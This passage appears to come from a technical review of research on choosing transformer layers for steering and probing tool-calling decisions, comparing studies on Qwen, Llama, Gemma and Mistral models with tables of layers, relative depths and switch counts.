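A more serious problem is that the curve counts only calls, and steering can reduce calls by damaging the output. In one of the paper's checks, the researchers replaced the headings with a JSON format and computed a new vector for it. Tool use fell, which would look like success in a sweep that counted only calls, but accuracy also fell because the model wrote malformed text.

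Reducing tool calls can also be harmful even when the output is intact. On maths problems, steering Llama 3.1 8B cut calls from 1.93 to 0.35 per problem and lowered accuracy only from 51.0% to 48.3%. On questions that need up-to-date information, it cut calls from 2.05 to 1.50 and lowered accuracy from 56% to 45%. The sweep tested only suppression, and the best layer for preventing calls may not be the best for inducing them.

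In the August sweep, Chen and colleagues tested both directions by adding the steering vector at each layer of Qwen3-4B in turn, with α from −4 to 4. On held-out prompts, they measured the change in the call-opening token's log-probability in nats (natural-log units). A change of 2 nats multiplies or divides a probability by about 7, and a change of 37 nats by about 10¹⁶.

| Layer | Effect on the log-probability of a call |
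|---|---|
| Below 7 | Less than 2 nats, even at α = ±4 |
| 21 to 24 | Strong, and always in the expected direction |
| 22 | 37 nats from α = −4 to α = 4, with about 80% of it between −2 and 2 |
| 27 | Down 11.6 nats at α = −2, but only 3.9 at α = −4 |
| Last few | The largest changes, but erratic |

Chen and colleagues chose layer 22 because they wanted a large effect that also grew steadily with the strength α. Choosing by size alone would have led them to one of the last layers. Requiring steady growth is sensible because a developer who increases the strength needs to know whether the call rate will rise or fall. At layer 27, doubling the strength undid two thirds of the effect.

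The 37-nat range overstates how much the intervention changes the model's output. A log-probability can't be higher than 0, so the average at α = −4 must have been −37 or lower. At −10, a tool call already has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and lowering it further makes almost no difference to what the model writes. Ranking layers by total range can therefore favour a layer that makes unlikely calls even less likely over one that makes them likely enough to occur.

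A better measure for this purpose is the margin, which is the call token's score minus the highest score among the other tokens. Under greedy decoding, the model opens a call when the margin is positive, so the share of prompts where the margin changes sign is the share where the model changes whether it opens a call. Chen and colleagues guarded against the problem differently, by confirming their choice with generated answers.

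Part of the weak effect in early layers comes from how the steering vector was computed. The last prompt token is the same in every prompt, so the difference between the group averages at that token is zero before the first layer and builds up from layer to layer. At equal α, early layers therefore probably received a much smaller push. They may still be bad places to steer, but a fair test would give every layer a push of the same size relative to its hidden states.

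### Why a readable layer can be a poor place to steer

A little calculus shows what a probe leaves out. Let m be the margin, and let g be its gradient at some layer, which lists how much m changes for a small change in each number of the hidden state. If we add a small vector αv at that layer, then

change in m ≈ α × (g·v)

The gradient g depends on everything the later layers do. Fitting a probe uses only the hidden states and their labels, so a high AUROC gives no information about g.

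In the toy example from the earlier sections, the difference of means was (1.33, 0), so steering along it changes only the first number. Suppose the later layers used only the second number. Then g·v would be zero and steering would have no effect at any strength, even though the probe would be just as accurate.

In the July paper, Chen and colleagues fitted a probe on Llama 3.1 70B that separated "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering along the probe's direction left 1.235 tool calls per maths problem, while steering along the difference of means left 0.235. This compares two directions rather than two layers, but it shows that perfect separation doesn't guarantee strong control.

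One possible reason is that a probe's weights are not a typical movement of the hidden state. If the two groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the best linear classifier has the direction

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group averages and Σ is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the states vary little. These are helpful for classification, but the later layers may have little use for them. Probe weights don't always steer badly, however. Cheng and colleagues used them to correct most of the wrong decisions in two smaller models.

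*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what affects behavior in models trained with images. The study removed directions from the models' hidden states while they solved text-only puzzles. Two of the models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for generating and understanding images. Removing a direction taken from the generation pathway hurt performance on spatial puzzles more than on logic puzzles, by 16.8 percentage points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. A probe could also read spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing directions there did not specifically hurt performance on spatial puzzles. The study did not test tool calls, so it shows only that the gap also occurs in other tasks.

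Every layer adds to the hidden state, so an early edit can end up as a small part of the total. If a method changes the hidden state only at the last prompt token, later layers can also still retrieve "4,817 × 926" from the user's message and arrive at the original decision. No later layer can undo an edit at the last layer, but that edit can only change the scores for the next token. Steering there might reliably change the output without affecting how the model reached its decision.

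### Steering vector against output direction

Wu and colleagues devised a way to tell these effects apart. Their vectors switch a model from one tool to another, rather than turning calls on and off, but the same test would work for either. They gave each model 15 tools whose names all began with different tokens, and a prompt that ended just before the tool's name. Each of the 210 ordered pairs of tools was one trial, in which the request called for tool A and the edit pushed towards tool B. At each layer they compared four vectors of equal length:

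- the steering vector v, the average hidden state for tool B minus the average for tool A
- the output direction u, built from the model's output weights so that it directly raises the score of tool B's name
- the steering vector without its output part, v − (v·u)u with u scaled to length 1, stretched back to the original length
- a random vector

The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate what to expect. Each hidden state has two numbers, and m is now the score of tool B's name minus the score of tool A's. At the last layer, m depends only on the first number, so g = (1, 0). The layers after the middle layer mostly use the second number of its hidden state, so g = (0.1, 0.9) there. Each entry is g·v, the change in m when α = 1.

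| Vector | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector (0.6, 0.8) | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| Output direction (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Steering vector without its output part (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0 |

In Qwen 3 4B, the steering vector switched more calls than the output direction at middle layers, but near the last layer the output direction switched at least as many. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Random vectors switched at most three of the 210 pairs at any layer tested, so the size of the intervention can't explain the results.

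Wu and colleagues define the peak layer as the layer where the steering vector has its largest lead over the output direction. After they removed the vector's components along all 15 tools' output directions, 92% to 100% of the switches remained at the three models' peak layers, but no more than two of the 210 pairs still switched at the last layer.

The last-layer result is almost mathematically necessary. Only a rescaling and the output projection follow that layer, so a vector added there can change the choice only by raising the new name's score relative to the old one's. The middle-layer result is more informative because the vector must work mainly through something that later layers convert into a name, such as information about what kind of tool the request needs.

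The researchers measured the steering vector's lead on the same requests they had used to choose the peak layers, which tends to exaggerate the lead. But the vector was still ahead at those layers when they repeated the test on different held-out requests.

The steering vector captures only part of what matters at a layer. Wu and colleagues took pairs of requests for different tools and copied the difference between their hidden states from one run into the other. In five models, they found 29 layers at which copying the whole difference closed at least a fifth of the gap between the two tools' scores. At those layers, copying only the part along the steering vector had 30% to 84% of the effect of copying the whole difference.

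Despite all this, steering at α = 0.7 switched more calls at the last layer than at the peak layers. Some arithmetic suggests why. If a request's final hidden state is close to the average for tool A, then the steered state is roughly

h′ ≈ 0.3 × (average for A) + 0.7 × (average for B)

Apart from a rescaling that affects all the scores equally, the scores are linear in this state. Suppose tool B's name scores 10 below tool A's in the average state for A, and 10 above it in the average state for B. After steering with α = 0.7, B's score minus A's is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4, so the model writes tool B's name. Because the two gaps are the same size in this example, any α above 0.5 would be enough.

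At a middle layer, α = 0.7 also moves the state most of the way from A to B. However, later layers can still attend to the user's request for tool A and may add enough evidence for A to reverse the change. The last layer's higher success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model chooses its tool there.

### When the last layer is the right choice

If a developer only needs to change the first output token, the last layer is a good place to intervene, though steering may be unnecessary. Wu and colleagues found that, in every model, writing the first token of the target's name reached more pairs than last-layer steering did. Steering reached at most one pair that this method missed.

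The same reasoning applies to the decision to call a tool in Qwen3. Adding a constant to the score of the token that opens a call could replace last-layer steering, with a probe selecting which requests get the adjustment if necessary.

The first token doesn't always determine whether the model calls a tool. In Llama 3.1, raising the score of the curly bracket makes both tool calls and ordinary JSON answers more likely. A reasoning model writes its reasoning first, so a single edit at the last layer would directly change only the first token of that reasoning.

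A single last-layer edit at the end of the prompt also fails when tool names begin with the same token. Wu and colleagues' original tool list included get_weather, get_news, get_stock_price and get_directions. A push from get_weather towards get_news raises the score of "get", which the model would have written anyway. The model then computes the next token from hidden states the edit didn't change, and finishes the name as get_weather.

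This puts at least 45 of the 210 pairs out of reach. In 12 of them (4 × 3), both names start with "get". For each of the other 11 tools, a push towards any of the four "get" tools produces the same first token and therefore the same full name, so at least three of the four targets are unreachable, which rules out another 33 pairs. At most 165 pairs remain. Qwen 3 4B switched 71% of the 210 pairs, or about 149, and the three best models switched 161 to 163.

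Last-layer steering also fails on real tool lists when tool names start the same way. On BFCL, it switched 41% to 75% of calls when the two names began differently, and none when they shared a first word. It also failed on every sampled pair of tools from the same domain in ToolBench, a benchmark of real web services, because the names within each domain share a first token.

An edit at a middle layer could in principle avoid this limit, because the layers above it process the changed state and later tokens attend to the results. But α = 0.7 was too weak to separate the four "get" tools at any earlier layer tested. At α = 2, steering at the peak layer switched 24 of 36 trials in Gemma 3 4B but only two in Llama 3.1 8B and none in Qwen 3 4B. Wu and colleagues ran no random vectors at that strength, so even the Gemma result needs a control.

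Renaming the tools is a simpler solution. Once every name had a unique first token, the four "get" tools were as easy to reach as the others. If the names can't change, the software can write the shared part itself and intervene at its last token, just before the names diverge.

### A procedure for choosing the layer

The following procedure combines the useful parts of the four rules. It is for decisions that the first token doesn't settle, or for developers who want to know whether steering is better than a constant.

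1. Measure what a constant added to the call-opening token's score can achieve, if the model has such a token. This is the baseline for steering.
2. Fit a probe at every layer and shortlist all layers whose scores are within the error bars of the best, plus two or three on either side.
3. Compute a separate steering vector at each shortlisted layer, and scale it to the same fraction of the typical hidden state's length.
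4. On held-out prompts, add each vector at several positive and negative strengths and record the margin. Drop any layer where a stronger push reverses part of the effect within the range of strengths needed.
5. Repeat step 4 with control vectors of the same length.
6. At the best three to five layers, let the model write complete answers. Count valid calls, malformed calls and correct answers.
7. Choose the layer with the best results, and if several are tied, take the one that needs the weakest push. Then test it once on new prompts.

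If the probe is almost perfect at most layers, step 2 will remove very few of them. Harder prompts, such as pairs that differ in a single verb, may help. Otherwise the developer can test every second or third layer, then test the skipped layers around the best ones.

The sweep in step 4 can take fairly little compute. Testing all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B at eight strengths on 200 prompts takes 57,600 measurements. If the method changes only the last prompt token, this takes at most about as much compute as generating 57,600 tokens, or 150 answers of 384 tokens each. A method that changes every prompt token takes far more, which makes the shortlist more useful.

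The number of random control vectors determines how strong the evidence is. If the steering vector had no special effect, it would beat all N random vectors with probability 1/(N + 1), so 19 are enough for significance at the 5% level at one layer. Zhang and colleagues used 22 for most of their models and about 100 for two.

Random vectors are a weak control because they barely overlap with any direction the model uses. When Zhang and colleagues removed directions from Chameleon-7B, they also tested control directions that took away as much of the hidden state as the real one did. Removing the real direction still hurt spatial puzzles more than logic puzzles, by 15.2 percentage points, compared with −1.9 points for the controls. For steering, a difference of means computed after shuffling the labels is a harder test than a random vector, because it lies along directions in which the hidden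 states vary.

Step 6 should check the tool's name and arguments as well as the format, because a call to the wrong tool can still be valid JSON. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 96% of the unsteered model's calls named a tool permitted for the type of request, compared with 74% when the model was steered at α = 4.

Some of the held-out prompts should also use renamed tools. Qi and colleagues tested Wu and colleagues' steering method on Llama 3.1 8B, with vectors computed from a standard tool list. On that list, steering lowered the rate at which the model chose wrong or unavailable tools from 22.7% to 15.1%. When they replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name, steering raised the rate from 50.4% to 54.2%, because the vector had partly strengthened the model's habit of choosing certain tools. After they removed the component associated with that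 habit, steering lowered the rate on the standard list by only 4.7 points, so a sweep on that list alone would have favoured the original vector. However, the average error over six versions of the list now fell slightly instead of rising.

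## How far the best layer differs between model families

The layers that researchers have chosen for tool calling range from layer 16 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama to layer 51 in a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of that spread comes from the models having different numbers of layers. In the table below, 19 of the 21 choices fall between 0.50 and 0.75 of the model's depth. The differences within that range so far don't follow model families consistently.

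A blank cell repeats the entry above it.

| Study | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Label | Token position | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | Need for a tool | Last prompt token | Highest probe AUROC |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 21 of 28 | 0.75 | | | |
| | Llama 8B | 23 of 32 | 0.72 | | | |
| Chen and colleagues, July | Mistral 7B | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | Tool heading or reasoning heading | Marker that opens a heading | Elbow of the tool-call curve |
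| | Mistral Nemo 12B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | | | |
| | Mistral Small 24B | 19 of 40 | 0.48 | | | |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | | | |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 45 of 80 | 0.56 | | | |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 20 of 34 | 0.59 | Tool choice | Last prompt token, just before the tool's name | Largest lead of steering over the output direction |
| | Qwen 3 4B | 24 of 36 | 0.67 | | | |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | | | |
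| Qi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | Conflict between the model's habits and the tool list | Last prompt token | Earliest layer close to the best probe accuracy |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 51 of 80 | 0.64 | | | |
| | Qwen 3.5 9B | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | | | |
| | Qwen 3.5 27B | 38 of 64 | 0.59 | | | |
| | Mistral 7B | 21 of 32 | 0.66 | | | |
| | Mixtral 8x7B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | | | |
| Chen and colleagues, August | Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | Log-probability of a call | Last prompt token for the vector, every token for steering | Large, steady effect of steering |
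| | Gemma 4 E4B | 35 of 42 | 0.83 | | | |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 20 of 36 | 0.56 | Call made | Last prompt token, before any reasoning | Highest probe AUROC |
| | GLM-Z1-9B | 20 of 40 | 0.50 | | | |

Qi and colleagues give the number of layers with each result. The other layer counts are the standard ones for these models, and they fit what the papers report. For example, Chen and colleagues write that their five July layers all lie between 0.45 and 0.60 of the way through the model. With the counts above, those layers run from 0.48 to 0.58.

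### What relative depth removes

Some large gaps disappear when we divide each layer number by the model's total number of layers. Layer 45 of Llama 3.1 70B and layer 18 of Mistral 7B are 27 layers apart, but 45/80 and 18/32 are both 0.5625. In Wang and colleagues' results, the best layer is 23 of 32 for Llama 8B and 21 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's layer number is higher by two, but Qwen's layer is slightly deeper as a fraction of total layers (0.75 versus 0.72).

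Dividing the layer number by the model's layer count can also create a gap between models probed at the same layer. Esakkiraja and colleagues report their main probe results at layer 20 for both of their models, which is 0.56 of the way through Qwen3-4B and 0.50 of the way through GLM-Z1-9B. Wang and colleagues compared three Qwen2.5 models at layer 18, which they called a fixed middle layer. Layer 18 is 0.75 of the way through the smallest model, which has 24 layers, and 0.64 of the way through the other two.

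Comparing layers by relative depth assumes that each stage of processing takes up the same fraction of the layers in a longer model. Qi and colleagues' results support this for models of different sizes in one family. The best layer in the smaller Llama was 20 of 32, which scales to layer 50 of 80 in the larger one, and they found 51. The best layer in the smaller Qwen was 19 of 32, which scales to layer 38 of 64 in the larger one, and they found 38. Counting the same number of layers back from the end would have given 68 for the larger Llama and 51 for the larger Qwen. The July results fit less well, since layer 16 of 32 scales to layer 40 in the 70B Llama, where Chen and colleagues chose 45.

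### Comparisons within one study

Comparing models within a study is fairer, because the rule, the label and the token position stay the same.

The best layers in Wang and colleagues' two Qwen2.5 models are 0.11 apart in relative depth. The larger model's best layer is only 0.03 from Llama's, so size seems to matter more than family here, if either does. Even the 0.11 gap is doubtful, because the probes were almost perfect at several layers.

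Chen and colleagues' July sweep covers three Mistral models and two Llama models. The average relative depth is 0.54 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, which shows no sign of a family difference. The spread within Mistral is much larger than that gap. Mistral Nemo and Mistral Small both have 40 layers, but their elbows are four layers apart. Different training text for the vectors can't explain this, because the researchers computed them from worked examples written by GPT-4o for all five models.

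Qi and colleagues studied six models, two from each of three developers. They fitted one set of probes for conflicts over the tool and another for conflicts over argument names. The table gives the relative depth of each chosen layer and, in brackets, its range over five random splits of the data.

| Model | Conflict over the tool | Conflict over argument names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 (0.59–0.66) | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) |
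| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 (0.63–0.65) | 0.73 (0.71–0.74) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.59 (0.53–0.66) | 0.72 (0.69–0.78) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.59 (0.58–0.63) | 0.66 (0.64–0.69) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.63 (0.59–0.66) | 0.69 (0.66–0.72) |

This is probably the best comparison of probes across families. The tool-conflict probes were 86% to 89% accurate, which left room for accuracy to differ between layers, and the researchers tested every layer. The depths in the first column are slightly earlier for both Qwen models than for the other four models. This may reflect a family effect, but the difference is small and rests on two models per family. An analysis of variance, which compares the spread between families with the spread within them, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for these six depths, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

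The second column shows no evidence of a family effect (p is about 0.55). In that column, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Mistral 7B have the same best layer, 23 of 32, while the two Qwen models have different ones.

Changing the label shifts the best layer more consistently than changing the model does. The best layer for argument names is later in all six models, by two to four layers in the four models with 32 layers. Among those four, the best layer for a given label differs by at most two.

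The largest gap in the main table between two families under one rule is in Chen and colleagues' August paper, with Qwen3-4B at a relative depth of 0.61 and Gemma 4 E4B at 0.83. They mapped Qwen3-4B layer by layer but gave a single number for Gemma, so we can't tell how much control they would have lost at Gemma's layer 26, which is close to Qwen's relative depth.

### Gemma, Qwen and Llama depth by depth

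Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B from one tool to another at eight depths, with the same tools, requests and steering strength. The table covers the depths around each model's peak. Each count is the number of switches among 210 ordered pairs of tools, on the list where every name starts with a different token. The output direction here raises the score of the new tool's name and lowers the score of the old one's.

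| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Steering vector | Output direction | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 0.47 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| | 20 | 0.59 | 108 | 37 | 71 |
| | 23 | 0.68 | 170 | 203 | −33 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 21 | 0.58 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| | 24 | 0.67 | 123 | 69 | 54 |
| | 28 | 0.78 | 183 | 175 | 8 |
| | 32 | 0.89 | 189 | 205 | −16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | 16 | 0.50 | 63 | 9 | 54 |
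| | 19 | 0.59 | 121 | 72 | 49 |
| | 22 | 0.69 | 160 | 197 | −37 |

The lead is largest at layer 20 in Gemma, 24 in Qwen and 16 in Llama. Llama's peak is the least certain, because layer 19 is only five pairs behind. On the original tool list, layer 19 has the larger lead, 52 pairs to 44. It also has the larger lead on the renamed list if the output direction raises the new name without changing the old one (64 to 59).

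These margins are small compared with the effect of changing the test request. When Wu and colleagues changed which request they held out, the number of pairs that switched at Llama's layer 16 varied from 36 to 56. If layer 19 is the real peak, Llama's relative depth is 0.59, the same as Gemma's.

The depth at which steering begins to work is easier to locate because the counts jump there. The jump comes between layers 12 and 16 in Llama, 16 and 20 in Gemma, and 21 and 24 in Qwen. In relative depth, the range is 0.38 to 0.50 for Llama and 0.58 to 0.67 for Qwen, so the two don't overlap.

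A separate run with 30 pairs and stronger steering gave consistent results. Steering at Llama's layer 15 (0.47) switched 53% of the pairs, while steering at Qwen's layer 19 (0.53) switched none.

The output direction also overtakes the steering vector later in Qwen than in Gemma or Llama. This happens between layers 20 and 23 in Gemma and between layers 19 and 22 in Llama, about 0.59 to 0.69 of the way through both models. In Qwen, it happens between layers 28 and 32, or 0.78 to 0.89 of the way through.

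Two other checks in the paper pointed to similar layers. In an earlier sweep, the researchers arrived at layers 21, 25 and 18, though they tested some of the same requests they had used to build the vectors. When they swapped the outputs of single attention heads and feed-forward blocks between requests in Gemma and Qwen, the largest effect came within one or two layers of the peak.

Steering towards another tool starts to work later in this Qwen model than in this Llama model, by at least 0.08 of the model's depth. The experiment tested only one model per family, so it can't show whether steering also starts to work late in other Qwen models.

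### Does Qwen come later than Llama?

Four studies each used one rule to choose layers for both a Qwen and a Llama model. The fourth, by Choo and colleagues, probed for features of a request and involved no tool calls. A positive number means Qwen's layer is deeper than Llama's.

| Study | Label | Models | Qwen's relative depth minus Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Need for a tool | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 8B | −0.08 |
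| | | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 8B | +0.03 |
| Qi and colleagues | Conflict over the tool | Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 |
| | | Qwen 3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 70B | −0.04 |
| Wu and colleagues | Tool choice | Qwen 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.17 |
| Choo and colleagues | Outside information | Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | +0.56 |
| | Processing | | +0.34 |
| | Change to the world | | +0.22 |

The sign of the difference varies between studies. All the large positive values come from Qwen 3 models, while Qwen2.5 and Qwen 3.5 are close to Llama. Qwen 3 may be unusual, and "Qwen" may be too broad a category. But the three values from Choo and colleagues are weak evidence, because their best layers usually tied with other layers. Their processing probe was already accurate at layer 9 of Qwen (relative depth 0.25), about the same depth at which it peaked in the other three families.

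The order of Gemma and Qwen by depth also reverses between two studies. Gemma's peak is 0.08 shallower than Qwen's in Wu and colleagues' study, but Gemma's layer is 0.22 deeper in Chen and colleagues' August paper. Wu and colleagues used Gemma 3 and switched between tools, while Chen and colleagues used Gemma 4 and turned calls on and off. Either difference could explain the reversal.

The most consistent difference is between two individual models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers. Mistral 7B's best layer is two layers later in Chen and colleagues' July sweep and one layer later for Qi and colleagues' tool conflicts, though the two models tie on argument names. It is also one to six layers later for all three of Choo and colleagues' labels. If there were no real difference, three studies would still agree on the direction about one time in four. The larger Mistral models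 don't follow this pattern, since Mistral Small has the lowest relative depth in the table.

### The same model in different studies

Three studies probed Qwen3-4B, one each at layers 20, 22 and 24 of 36. The layer 22 study used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release with different post-training.

A peak at layer 22 or 23 would fit all three studies, although their labels differ and there is no strong reason to expect a single peak. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested every fourth layer, so their best result at layer 20 is compatible with a true peak anywhere between layers 16 and 24. In Wu and colleagues' data, the largest lead must lie above layer 21, where steering hardly worked, and below layer 28. Chen and colleagues found the strongest control from layer 21 to layer 24.

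The choices are further apart for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Two studies use layer 16, one uses layer 20, and another uses layer 23. This range covers 0.22 of the model's depth, which is as wide as the August gap between Qwen and Gemma, even though these models are the same size and from the same family.

Chen and colleagues (in July) and Qi and colleagues each tested both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so we can directly compare how much the best layer differs between studies with how much it differs between model families.

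| Study | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, July | 16 | 18 |
| Qi and colleagues | 20 | 21 |

The best layer for Llama and the best layer for Mistral are two layers apart in the first study and one apart in the second. Between the two studies, the best layer differs by four for Llama and by three for Mistral. The studies differ in their prompts, labels and token positions as well as in the rule, so this comparison can't isolate the rule's effect.

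We can apply a second rule to Wu and colleagues' counts. Suppose a developer wants the layer where the steering vector switches the most pairs, regardless of how well the output direction does. On the renamed list, that is layer 30 in Gemma (192 switches), layer 32 in Qwen (189) and layer 28 in Llama (169).

The new rule moves the choice by 8 to 12 layers. It also removes the difference between the families, since the relative depths are now 0.88, 0.89 and 0.88. The counts are nearly flat over the last few depths, so these numbers aren't precise either. Still, the ranking of the three models by depth, which seemed clear from the lead, depends on the rule used to choose the layer.

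### How precise the layer numbers are

One layer is about 0.03 of the depth of a 32-layer model, and several of the differences between families are about that size. Differences in how papers number layers can produce an error this large. The July paper by Chen and colleagues adds the vector to a layer's input, and the August paper by Chen and colleagues adds it to a layer's output. If both papers count from 0, "layer 16" in the July paper means the hidden state after 16 layers, while "layer 22" in the August paper means the state after 23.

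Coarse layer sampling is a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues test eight depths, spaced three or four layers apart, or about a tenth of the model's depth. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* covers 18 models but samples only every fifth layer, so a 32-layer model has six data points, each about 16% of its depth apart. Its main layer curves average models by size, which hides any difference between families.

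In the main table, only Qi and colleagues give a range for each best layer. They got these ranges by splitting the same 1,200 requests in five ways, so the ranges don't include the variation that a new set of requests would add. Even so, the range for Qwen 3.5 9B covers five layers and includes the whole range for Llama 3.1 8B.

No study in the main table includes more than three models per family, and Wu and colleagues' depth comparison includes only one from each.

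### What would count as a real difference

To show that families differ, a study would have to find a gap between them that is large compared with the spread inside each one. Suppose it measures n models from each of two families, and the relative depths within a family have a standard deviation of s. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

SE = s × √(2/n)

The within-family spread, s, is about 0.05 in Chen and colleagues' July results. With that spread, detecting a difference of 0.06 (two layers in a 32-layer model) at twice the standard error would take about six models per family. Detecting a difference of 0.17, as between Qwen and Llama in Wu and colleagues' study, would take only two or three. The spread for Qi and colleagues' tool-conflict probes is smaller, about 0.014, so with a precise rule a few models per family might be enough to detect small differences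 too.

The comparison should also include more than one generation of each family. If the best layer in Qwen 3 differs from Llama's, but the best layers in Qwen2.5 and Qwen 3.5 don't, then family is a poor predictor of the best layer in the next Qwen. Model sizes should match as far as possible, because comparing small Qwens with large Llamas would mix the effect of family with the effect of size.

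A study comparing families would need to test every layer with the same prompts, label, token position and layer numbering, and resample the prompts to get a range for each model's best layer. If a gap appears under one rule for choosing the best layer and disappears under another, it may still be real, but only for what the first rule measures. The claim that Qwen's best layer is later is too vague, because one family can have the later best layer for reading a conflict and the earlier one for switching tools. A testable version would be that steering starts to work later in Qwen.

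The late start of steering in Qwen 3 4B is the strongest candidate so far for a difference between model families. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen 3 8B and 14B and Gemma 3 12B and 27B at the last layer, with the same tools and requests. Repeating the eight-depth comparison on those models would show whether the delay holds across Qwen 3. Llama 3.1 8B is the only Llama size in their study, so the same check on Llama would require models they did not test.

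## Why the best layer differs

No explanation of why the best layer for tool calling differs between models has conclusive support yet. The clearest difference is that edits to the hidden state start to change the choice of tool at a later layer in Qwen 3 than in Llama 3.1. Possible causes include differences in pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and in instruction tuning, which later teaches it to follow requests.

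| Explanation | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and measurement | Tested, mostly on other behaviours | Can produce gaps as large as most of those between families |
| Model size | Partly tested | Little effect on relative depth within two families |
| Instruction tuning | Partly tested | Seems to change the last layers more than the middle ones |
| Pre-training | Partly tested | Base models already differ, but so do their architectures |
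| Architecture | Partly tested | Some suggestive patterns |
| Output format | Conjecture | The clearest difference persists when the format is the same |

### Noise, prompts and tasks

Some differences in the best layer between model families may be due to chance rather than to how the models work. When a probe is almost perfect at many layers, those layers are nearly tied, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that the highest-scoring layer then changes with the random seed.

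The best layer also varies between prompts within one model. *Where to Steer* (2026) compared the best steering layer for each prompt with a single fixed layer. The average distance was 3.8 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat and 6.5 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, or 12% and 16% of the models' depth. A model's single best layer is therefore a compromise between prompts. That layer could differ between two models tested on the same prompts if, for example, a multiplication prompt puts one model near the threshold for calling a tool and the other far from it.

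Token position can also have a large effect on which layer appears best. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) measured how well the hidden states at each layer separated two groups of answers. At the last token of the response, Qwen's separation was greatest in layers 24 to 30 for three behaviours, but steering worked best in layers 14 to 18. When the hidden states were averaged over the response tokens instead, the layers with the greatest separation were close to the best steering layers for most models and behaviours.

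Even the order of the families depends on the task. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found these best layers for steering:

| Task | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |
| Sycophancy | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Refusal | 20 | 10 | 8 |

Qwen's best layer is the latest in the table for sentiment and refusal but the earliest for toxicity, a pattern that a uniform delay in its processing would not produce. An explanation for tool calling may therefore have to be specific to tool calling. However, some of these layers are poor choices even for their own model. At Qwen's best layer for refusal, steering backfired in 71% of cases (the anti-steer rate).

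### Model size

In Wang and colleagues' study, the best layer shifts from 18 to 21 between two Qwen2.5 models. The number of layers can't explain this shift, because both models have 28. The models differ in size, but a single pair is weak evidence that size affects which layer is best.

The patching experiment by Wu and colleagues gives better evidence. They copied the difference between two requests' hidden states from one run into the other and measured how much of the gap between the two tools' scores this closed. The table shows the neighbouring tested layers between which that share first rose above half, with the share in brackets.

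| Model | Number of layers | Below half | Above half | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | layer 12 (12%) | layer 16 (68%) | 0.38–0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | layer 18 (32%) | layer 20 (76%) | 0.53–0.59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | layer 24 (11%) | layer 26 (65%) | 0.50–0.54 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 36 | layer 21 (14%) | layer 23 (69%) | 0.58–0.64 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 36 | layer 21 (23%) | layer 23 (78%) | 0.58–0.64 |

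Model size makes little difference here. The two Qwen models pass one half between the same two layers, although the larger model's hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the smaller model's has 2,560. Gemma 3 12B has 14 more layers than Gemma 3 4B, but both pass one half at nearly the same relative depth. These results also suggest that the late start in Qwen 3 4B is not specific to that model, though each row is based on only 16 to 24 pairs of requests.

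Having more layers can't fully explain Qwen's delay either. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same hidden-state size and number of attention heads per layer, but Qwen has four more layers. If the effect grows steadily between the tested layers, it passes one half by layer 16 in Llama and no earlier than layer 22 in Qwen. Even if all four extra layers came before that point, they would account for only four of the six or more layers of delay.

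### Instruction tuning

Wu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B to see what instruction tuning changes. They matched requests to the closest "tool vector" (a tool's average hidden state), using each version's own vectors and then the other version's. Both versions received the same plain prompt, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Layer | Base model, own vectors | Base model, tuned model's vectors | Tuned model, own vectors | Tuned model, base model's vectors |
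|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 55% | 68% | 53% |
| 22 | 55% | 51% | 62% | 52% |
| 33 (last) | 57% | 31% | 55% | 52% |

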